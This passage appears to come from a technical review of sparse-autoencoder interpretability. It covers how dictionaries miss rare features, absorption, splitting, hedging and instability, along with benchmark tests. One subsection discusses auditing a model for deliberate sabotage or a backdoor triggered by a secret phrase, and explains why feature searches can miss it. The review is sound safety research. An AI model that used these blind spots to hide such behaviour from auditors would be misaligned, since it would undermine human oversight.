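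They then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. The more often a concept's name appeared in text like the training data, the more likely it was to have a latent. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one token in 12 million.

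A power law would explain the pattern. In the layer with a billion features, if a dictionary had one latent for each of the D most common features, the rarest of those features would have a frequency of 1/D. Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one dedicated to a one-in-a-billion concept. The amount of data would have to grow too. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their 16-million-latent dictionary would contain such a concept about 40 times, but by this rule the dictionary would be far too small to give it a latent.

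How often a concept appears in training text may affect the model as well as the dictionary. The dictionaries' training text was very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's, so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other, and the model may represent rare concepts less distinctly. Separating the two effects would require training a dictionary on text where concepts that are rare in the model's training text are common.

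A dictionary can also represent a concept through a combination of latents, without one dedicated to it. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together specify New York City. The 40% of boroughs for which no latent was found may be represented this way, or the right latent may have ranked sixth or lower on the test prompt.

### The atomic-feature theory

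Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned the link between frequency and size into a theory. They postulate that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features, called atoms, from a fixed list, with non-negative values. The atoms' directions must also be distinct enough that two different lists of up to K values always give clearly different vectors. This is a stronger form of the spark condition in the identifiability theorems.

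Their main result, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which an atom is active. Let T(D) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the D most common. A dictionary with D latents then contains the atom, to a chosen accuracy, whenever

p ≥ C·T(D),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on D. The dictionary's loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible, and it must use the right number of active latents. No atom may always come with another particular atom. A growing dictionary should therefore keep the common atoms that it already has and add rarer ones.

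The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the theorem covers on the order of √D atoms, or about 360 for 131,072 latents, up to a constant. In the layer where the frequency is 1/i, T(131,072) is about 8.9. The theorem guarantees nothing there, because no atom can be active on more than 100% of inputs and the proof requires C to be well above 1. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of atoms in simulations and don't think the bound is tight.

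The case for the theory therefore rests on its three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary have a match in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data share the features that are common in both.
3. Large enough dictionaries contain both broad features and the narrower ones within them.

Peng and colleagues tested these on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors. Most runs drew about 2 billion vectors, counting repeats, so they used each vector around 23 times. Repeated passes help a dictionary fit the sample but can't add a feature that the sample lacks.

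For the first prediction, two latents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7.

| Latents | Gemini: matched in every larger dictionary | Nemotron: matched in every larger dictionary | Gemini: matched in a dictionary of the same size with a different random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

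These figures are higher than one would expect if every increase in dictionary size replaced the old latents with narrower ones. More common latents were also more likely to persist. At the three largest sizes tested for this, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time.

The last column shows that reproducible latents can still be lost in larger dictionaries. In the 512-latent dictionary, 470 latents matched one in the dictionary with a different random start, but only 303 had a match in every larger dictionary, so at least 167 were reproducible at that size but lost at some larger size. Peng and colleagues explain such cases as "molecules", single latents that combine several atoms. In the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, for example, one latent responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the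 Transformers films, which have separate latents in the largest dictionary.

Their test of the third prediction used known hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. At every level of the hierarchies, average recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some broad features disappeared at medium dictionary sizes and returned at larger ones. In the smallest Gemini dictionary, the latent for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents it was active on 24%, because a separate latent was active on most of these words instead. With 131,072 latents it was active on 95%.

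The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use 128 latents per input, as the largest ones did, so the number of active latents can matter as much as dictionary size. Allowing more isn't always better, though, because the share of the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that persisted fell from 72.6% with 32 active latents to 58.7% with 128.

These results make it unlikely that dictionaries are arbitrary, but they are weaker evidence that the recovered directions are the network's own features. SAEs of different sizes share a training objective, so they could share the same errors. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions on the residual stream next.

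### Changing the training text

To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text. In one pair of mixtures, one contained only datasets built from Wikipedia and the other had none. Between 26 and 59% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in another. At most 15% of the directions that PCA found in the same mixtures had a match, and typically only about 1% did. Latents that were common in both mixtures were the most likely to match, as the theory predicts.

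The dictionaries do share latents, but in most comparisons more than half of the latents had no match. Some of this mismatch comes from random initialization. Two 32,768-latent dictionaries trained on identical data differ in almost half of their latents, and Peng and colleagues don't report the same comparison for dictionaries with 16,384 latents.

The choice of text matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature occurs once in a billion tokens of general text, but only in medical writing, which makes up 0.1% of that text. Within medical writing, it occurs once in a million tokens. A sample of 500 million medical tokens would contain it about 500 times, while a general sample of the same size would probably miss it. The medical text also contains fewer common features from other subjects, which leaves more latents for medical features.

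*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on a single domain with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of general dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. The specialised dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance at every sparsity level tested. Replacing the real activations with their reconstructions also degraded Gemma's predictions less. This better fit could come from finding rare features or from describing common ones more finely.

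Narrow text can also hide features. If every document is medical, the feature "this text is medical" is always active, and the decoder can reproduce it with its constant term instead of a latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every child in the sample asks about animals and nobody else does, "the reader is a child" and "the text is about animals" will look like one feature. Adding more of the same questions won't separate them, but adding a few hundred children's questions about a different topic, such as tax law, might.

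Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried several ways of training SAE dictionaries for chat models, and all worked about equally well. By default, they recommend starting with a dictionary trained on general pretraining text and continuing to train it on a small amount of chat data. This keeps the broad coverage and adds examples of the behaviour under study.

### The error that remains

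Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the improvement slows down. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 60 active latents per token. As Shi and colleagues report it, the share of variance left unexplained is

0.186 + 2.708·D^(−0.317),

where D is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and, if the curve continues to hold, 19% for a billion. Halving the part above 0.186 takes about nine times as many latents. However large D becomes, the curve never falls below 18.6%.

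Errors of this kind can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest dictionary, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Yet the same dictionary scores 98.2% on a common measure that compares this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero.

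Part of the error can be predicted linearly from the activation. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from activation vectors h to their error vectors and tested it on held-out activations. The map's R², averaged over the coordinates, was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. Missing features could explain this, because if a dictionary ignored some subspace entirely, its error would be the part of h in that subspace, which is a linear function of h. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted errors weren't closely enough aligned with h for shrinkage to be the whole explanation.

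In the middle layers, the predictable part of the error was smaller for larger dictionaries, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same at a fixed number of active latents. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part comes mostly from features the dictionary hasn't learned yet and from dense activity that no sparse dictionary fits well. They attribute most of the unpredictable part to mistakes the SAE introduces.

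Their follow-up tests support the distinction only modestly. They trained a new dictionary on each part, which left 54% of the variance unexplained for the predictable part and 59% for the remainder. Each part harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. They also kept a dictionary's directions but replaced its one-step encoder with an iterative search for better latent values. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the remainder hardly changed, so poor encoding is probably not the main cause of the remainder.

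The 18.6% is an extrapolation, so it may not be a share of the layer that dictionaries can never reach. A part of the error that shrinks very slowly would look constant over the sizes tested. When Gao and colleagues fitted dictionaries to unstructured Gaussian data, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.04. At that rate, eight times as many latents remove only about 8% of the error.

The floor also changes with the method. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, it falls from about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents to about 18% with 128. If the floor came from a fixed set of unreachable features, it would not change with the number of active latents. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that the floor describes one fitted curve and is not a proven limit for every method of recovering features.

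Unexplained variance is a poor measure of missing features. Noise could account for the entire error floor even if a dictionary could capture every feature. A dictionary with almost no error could also lack a feature that matters once in a billion tokens.

### When a search finds no latent

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model deliberately inserts security flaws into code, and finds no latent for doing so. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to security flaws, deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned against reading too much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without doing it. The absence of a latent needs as much care, because how strongly it counts as evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the feature if it existed.

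Suppose the auditor starts out 50% confident that the model has the feature. If the search would find an existing feature 60% of the time, roughly the rate for the London boroughs, then finding nothing lowers that probability to 29%. If the search would find it only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 49%.

The auditor can estimate this rate by running the same search for concepts that the model has demonstrably learned and that are about as rare in the training text as the suspected behaviour. The estimate will be too optimistic if the behaviour is harder to describe or recognise than these concepts. For example, deliberate sabotage is probably harder to describe or recognise than a London borough.

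Some features never occur in ordinary text. If a model inserts flaws only after a secret phrase appears, a general sample will contain neither the phrase nor the behaviour. Adding more text of the same kind or using a larger dictionary will not reveal them. The auditor needs text in which the behaviour happens, which may be hard to produce without knowing the phrase.

Even a search with a high success rate covers only dedicated latents in the layers searched. The model could represent the behaviour through a combination of latents, as in the New York example, or in another layer. If the auditor has examples of the behaviour, they can train a probe on some and test it on the rest to check whether a layer carries information about the behaviour, even if no latent is dedicated to it.

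## How a fitted dictionary gets features wrong

Even when a dictionary has a latent for a feature, the latent may be inactive on some inputs that have the feature, cover only part of it, or mix it with another feature. More data often doesn't fix these errors, because a wrong dictionary can score better on the training objective than the right one.

### Absorption

Suppose a layer represents two features of a word. The feature "starts with S" has direction w1, and the feature "is the word *short*" has direction w2. The second never occurs without the first, so researchers call the first the parent and the second the child. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has the value 1 when active. The activation vector is then w1 + w2 for "short", w1 for other words that start with S, and 0 for words that don't.

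Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, analyse a family of dictionaries for this case. Each has two latents and depends on a number δ between 0 and 1:

z1 = ReLU((w1 − δ·w2)·h), with direction w1

z2 = ReLU(w2·h), with direction w2 + δ·w1

For most S words, z1 is 1 and z2 is 0, so the reconstruction is w1. For "short", z1 is 1 − δ and z2 is 1, so the reconstruction is

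(1 − δ)·w1 + (w2 + δ·w1) = w1 + w2.

Both are exactly right for any δ, but the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent values, falls as δ grows. If a fraction p10 of inputs are other S words and a fraction p11 are "short", the average penalty is p10 + p11·(2 − δ).

| δ | Parent latent on "short" | Child latent on "short" | Child latent's direction | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w2 | 2 |
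| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | w2 + 0.5·w1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w2 + w1 | 1 |

At δ = 1 the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, and the child latent supplies both directions, which is called absorption. The calculation lets the child latent's direction get longer, so it overstates how much absorption lowers the penalty under the usual fixed-length rule. With every direction scaled back to length 1, the penalty on "short" still falls, from 2 to 1.41. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another feature, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK dictionaries too.

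The proof covers only this family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. But training does produce absorption in simple cases. With four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child but still recovered the other two.

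The "short" example comes from a real dictionary, fitted to layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short", although a linear probe reads the first letter correctly and the model can spell the word. A different latent, for variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's similarity. But it is about five times as active as the first latent is when that one is active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. Removing it had no significant effect once they had taken out the part of its direction that lies along the probe's.

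Looking only at the inputs that activate the S latent most strongly won't reveal the problem, because those words do start with S. Absorption shows up in the inputs that a probe classifies correctly but the latent misses. It also leaves a mismatch between the encoder and the decoder. The parent latent's encoder has a negative component along the child's direction, while the child latent's decoder has a positive component along the parent's.

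Partial absorption is harder to spot. In a toy model where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 when both features were fully active. It was inactive when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the hierarchy isn't strict. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value was still only 0.67 with both present.

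The average absorption rate for first-letter features reached about 35% in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and it was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues think this rate is too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. Shi and colleagues note that it depends on three thresholds set by hand, and that nobody has estimated how often it includes false positives. The evidence that absorption happens, from the removal experiment on "short", is stronger than the evidence for the 35% rate. Even occasional absorption matters for monitoring, because a general deception latent could be inactive on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

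### Splitting

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which can be harmless. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and with "l", which an investigator can easily recognise and combine.

But a larger dictionary can contain latents for combinations of features that the network represents separately, like the single latent for children asking about animals. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents would be enough, but a sparsity penalty favours nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

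In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov and colleagues (2024) tested whether splitting can lower the loss when the data have only two components. They drew points from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, centred on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 2. The desired dictionary has two latents, one pointing at each centre. They compared the best such dictionary with one of 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same two clouds. The larger dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty strength up to about 7. At higher strengths, the two-latent dictionary is active on fewer than 2% of points. The construction doesn't depend on a training sample, so more data would not reverse the result. When they trained SAEs with many latents, the SAEs also used many of them.

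The extra latents probably reduce the error by fitting noise. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from the spread within the clouds and 4 from the centres. A dictionary that ignores the spread therefore leaves about 96% of the squared length unexplained. How far this applies to language models depends on how much of their activations is unstructured.

Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Which name comes first is a yes-or-no property, but Shi and colleagues report that the dictionary split it across at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. Nobody seems to have shown that these latents have separate roles in the model.

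With the same sentences, Makelov and colleagues found a related error, which they call occlusion. In one attention head, their dictionaries had a latent for almost every name in Mary's role, but never for more than 22 of the 216 names in John's role, even with up to 8,192 latents and 100,000 examples, which is more than the number of possible combinations in the data. The features for John's role are slightly weaker than those for Mary's. When the researchers weakened the features for Mary's role, more latents for John's role appeared.

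### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents tends to merge features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with a single latent and two perpendicular features, where the second occurs only with the first. Suppose the activation h is w1 on 30% of inputs, w1 + w2 on 10%, and 0 on the rest. A latent along w1 represents the first feature perfectly but misses the second, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards w2 lowers the error to 0.07, because squaring gives one large error more weight than several small ones. A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the tilt, since the latent is active on the same inputs with or without it.

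Features that merely tend to occur together also get mixed, unless the penalty is strong enough. If two features occur together less often than chance, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing feature, and raising the penalty doesn't help. If the features are independent, the latent is correct, but the decoder's constant term includes some of the missing feature.

The researchers looked for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose some of that feature once a new latent represents it. The old latents changed this way by more than chance would explain at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger in the small dictionaries. In one case, a new latent represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent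 that lost the most of that feature was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to stylesheets.

Larger dictionaries have more absorption but less hedging. Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations without the rest, but this increases hedging because those latents then behave like a very small dictionary. Giving the smaller groups of latents less weight improved several benchmark scores but eliminated neither error.

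### The wrong number of active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature will mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained SAEs on five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on an average input. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE limited to an average of two active latents per input recovered all five features, but one limited to 1.8 did not, although its training started from the correct answer. Its latents for the other four features each gained a component of the co-occurring feature.

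In a larger test, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and 11 active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with a dictionary of the true directions. When both could use only five latents per input, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, and the true dictionary had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and by that measure they would reject the correct dictionary here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the number of active latents is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it.

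Allowing too few active latents makes every latent mix features, while allowing too many does this to some latents but leaves many correct. In tests, starting with a high number of active latents and lowering it during training led to the right features, but starting low and raising it did not fully undo the damage.

Mixing makes latents more similar to one another, because many of them pick up pieces of the same features. In the toy models, the average similarity between latents was lowest when the number of active latents was set correctly. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply below about 200 active latents per token, and probes that use only a few latents worked best near the same point. Many public dictionaries use fewer than 100 active latents per token.

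For some layers the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low. The curve can also be misleading if the network gives related features similar directions, as it may do for the months. One setting may not suit every latent. At 750 active latents, some latents in a Gemma dictionary seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

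### Is the network doing the merging?

The constructed cases of absorption, splitting and hedging all have fewer features than dimensions, so none of them involves superposition. The same errors could therefore occur in a layer whose features never overlap. These cases are evidence against SAEs as a method, but they don't show whether networks store more features than they have dimensions.

Shi and colleagues object to calling every merged latent an error. Networks sometimes merge correlated features, and a dictionary that reproduces the merger describes the network correctly, even if it differs from the investigator's list of features. In a toy model, the investigator knows which features went in, but the layer may not keep them all separate.

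Inputs that have one feature without the other can help show whether the network merged the two features or only the dictionary did. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, along (2, 1), for children asking about animals. An investigator could record activations for children's questions about tax law and adults' questions about animals. If the network has merged "the reader is a child" with "the text is about animals", both sets of activations will lie along (2, 1), and no decoder will be able to tell them apart. If they lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the layer keeps the features separate and the latent misdescribes the layer. Even then, a later layer might respond only to the combination, in which case the merged latent would accurately describe what that later layer uses.

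The objection is weaker for "short". The latent for that word affected spelling only through its component along the "starts with S" probe, which suggests that the model used the same direction for "short" as for other S words. The dictionary assigned that direction to two latents, and the label of the general one would not warn a user that "short" is an exception.

### Features that lie on curves

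Some language models represent days of the week and months as circles, which don't fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues credit this finding to Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), who found both circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and a circle for years in GPT-2 small. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a model that has to count characters. The model represents the count along a curve in a few dimensions and transforms this curve to do the task.

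A dictionary can represent a circle of radius 1 in two ways. Four latents, pointing both ways along two perpendicular axes, reproduce every point exactly but usually need two active at a time. Twenty-four latents spaced evenly around the circle need only one active at a time, with a squared error that averages about 0.6% of the squared length. A tight limit on active latents can favor the second way, which makes one feature look like 24. Each latent can have a sensible label, such as "early in the week", without any of the labels mentioning the circle.

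Bhalla, Fel and colleagues explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that real dictionaries mix the two. They tested five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and measured how well a group of latents reconstructed each curve as they added more latents to the group. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so it did not come from a compact group. For the years, most dictionaries had some latents that picked out decades and others that picked out the final digit.

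An investigator who suspects a curve should look for groups of latents, but comparing the latents' directions isn't always enough to find them. Bhalla and colleagues could separate the groups for colours, days and temperatures by which latents were active together, but not by how similar their directions were.

Networks vary in how much they rely on these shapes. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing the circular part of a layer's activation had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 small has clean circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody tested whether it used the circles. They could also come from separate, correlated features, as in the compressed word records of Prieto and colleagues.

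### Do latents have smaller parts?

Early on, researchers hoped that a large enough SAE dictionary would reveal a network's basic units. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical if they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further, and they tested whether SAE features meet the last two requirements.

To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, researchers added latents to them from larger dictionaries fitted to the same layer. If a latent resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it closely resembled an existing latent, adding it made the reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then included the same thing twice. Some latents resembled several in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

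They then trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, a second SAE with 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four of its latents for each original one.

This is good evidence that many directions have shared parts, but it doesn't establish that the network builds "Einstein" from those parts. A network could represent Einstein as a single feature with a direction close to those of other scientists and other Germans, and the second SAE would find the same parts. The second SAE also leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and its own sparsity rule can produce the errors described above. Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist in larger dictionaries, so some latents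 may still be basic units. But the evidence does show that we can't assume each latent in one dictionary is a basic unit without further tests.

### Different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their latents when they differed only in their random start. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of the latents in GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 latents. Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap, since Peng and colleagues also found that matches became rarer as dictionaries grew, but the models and methods differ too.

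Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

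| Training rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones and more often responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But averages over ordinary text can hide a latent that matters on rare inputs.

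Taken together, the unstable latents from one run span nearly the same part of the activation space as those from another, so they are not just noise. In a synthetic test that shows how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues generated activations in 32 dimensions from 80 ordinary features and 20 features whose directions all lie in one plane. The 80 ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the region they occupied was partly reproducible. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition, and different sets of latents can account for the same activations.

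For GPT-2, the evidence for a shared subspace is weaker than it sounds. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and a random subspace of that size would capture more than half of the variance in randomly chosen directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the plane is a possible cause of instability, and that they haven't proved that it causes every unstable latent.

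Reproducible latents can still be wrong, since every run can repeat the same absorption and hedging. In the table, TopK dictionaries become more stable as fewer latents are active, yet having too few active latents caused Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's dictionaries to mix features. Agreement between runs is even weaker evidence if they start from the same directions, as they did for a type of SAE with a reputation for stability that Shi and colleagues describe. When Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave the runs independent starts, its stability advantage disappeared.

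## Testing features against known answers and random controls

Dictionaries that agree with one another can share the same mistakes, so an evaluator also needs an outside reference. A sensible order is to start with data whose features the researchers chose, move on to networks whose features are partly known, compare the dictionary with random ones, and only then intervene on the network.

### Known directions

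Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. Each feature was active on 0.625% of inputs, so an average input had 20 active features, with values near 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true number of features and the average number active. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

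Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps the same number of latents on every input, whereas BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so one input may use 30 latents and another 10. The other two types also control only the average number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the strict limit leaves training less room to settle on a different solution, but they didn't test this. The number of active features in their data typically varied by four or five from input to input. A flexible limit suits such data better, so TopK's advantage probably comes from how training proceeds.

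Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the true features, as a rough calculation shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector has a cosine similarity with it of about a third and accounts for about 11% of its squared length. If we subtract that part and repeat the search until we have used 20 directions, about a tenth of the squared length remains. So a dictionary unrelated to the true features could explain about 90% of the variance, given a good enough encoder.

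Korznikov and colleagues also ran a version in which the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

These recovery rates probably don't carry over to language models, because the synthetic layer is more crowded. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a reading along an active feature's own direction has a signal of about 1 and typical interference of √(20/100), or about 0.45. On a typical input, about 40 inactive features would read above 1. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, typical interference would be about 0.26.

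*SynthSAEBench* is a less crowded test with more realistic relations between features. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies of parents and children, and children of the same parent are never active together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

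The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and scores it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences it catches). A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. This comparison favours the probes, because they have labels and because a dictionary with too few latents tends to merge features. Still, the probes' scores show that the layer contained the information in a readable form. Every feature in this data is a direction, so features of some other kind can't explain the SAEs' lower scores.

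On the benchmark, a matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction of all the types tested but was one of the worst at matching the features, so ranking SAEs by reconstruction error would have put it first. This type of SAE picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before it picks the next. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its match with the features got worse, because it was fitting the overlaps between features.

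Of the tests in this section, only the synthetic ones directly check whether a method has identified a feature's direction. They show whether the method can succeed under conditions the researchers chose, which may differ from those in a real network.

### Known board states

Networks trained on board games let researchers check some features against known answers. A transformer that predicts moves from records of chess games has to keep track of the board, and researchers know which piece is on every square. Shi and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that used such networks to test dictionaries.

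The study used two measures. Coverage is how well a single latent, with a threshold, can classify each property of the board. Board reconstruction combines latents. For each property, it selects the latents that are right at least 95% of the time, then predicts the property in new games whenever any of them is active.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
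| Dictionaries, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The second row shows that dictionaries don't find a chessboard in every network that processes chess records. The third row shows that nearly all the tested properties were readable from the layer, so the low coverage comes from the dictionaries. The dictionaries scored much higher on board reconstruction than on coverage, which suggests that several latents often shared one property, each indicating it reliably but only in some cases. Feature splitting would produce this pattern.

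A high score can also come from cues that have little to do with the board. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, a dictionary still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. Many of its correct answers were about pieces on their starting squares, and when Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares, the score fell to 0.01. A probe on a network with random weights scored 0.89 on whether a player could still castle, which can partly be predicted from the move number. An evaluator testing for "the reader is a child" should also check for such cues, like short sentences or spelling mistakes.

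The answer key covers only the properties the researchers thought of. A latent that matches none of them may be meaningless, or it may track a property missing from the key.

### Random directions with sensible labels

The true features of a language model aren't known, so researchers often judge latents by whether the texts that activate them have something in common, which can be misleading. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the sentences that most strongly activated particular directions in the language model BERT. Random directions often seemed to have a clear meaning too, and a direction's apparent meaning could change when the sentences came from a different collection of text.

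Automated scoring is stricter because a second model has to apply the label to other text, much as in Tigges and colleagues' test of neuron descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues used a version in which the label comes from up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and is then tested on 100 other passages. Half of these activate the latent, so random guessing would score 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues used this score and others to compare fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was constrained. The results below are for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents, fitted to a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the "nearly frozen" version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

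| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions nearly frozen | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions frozen | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

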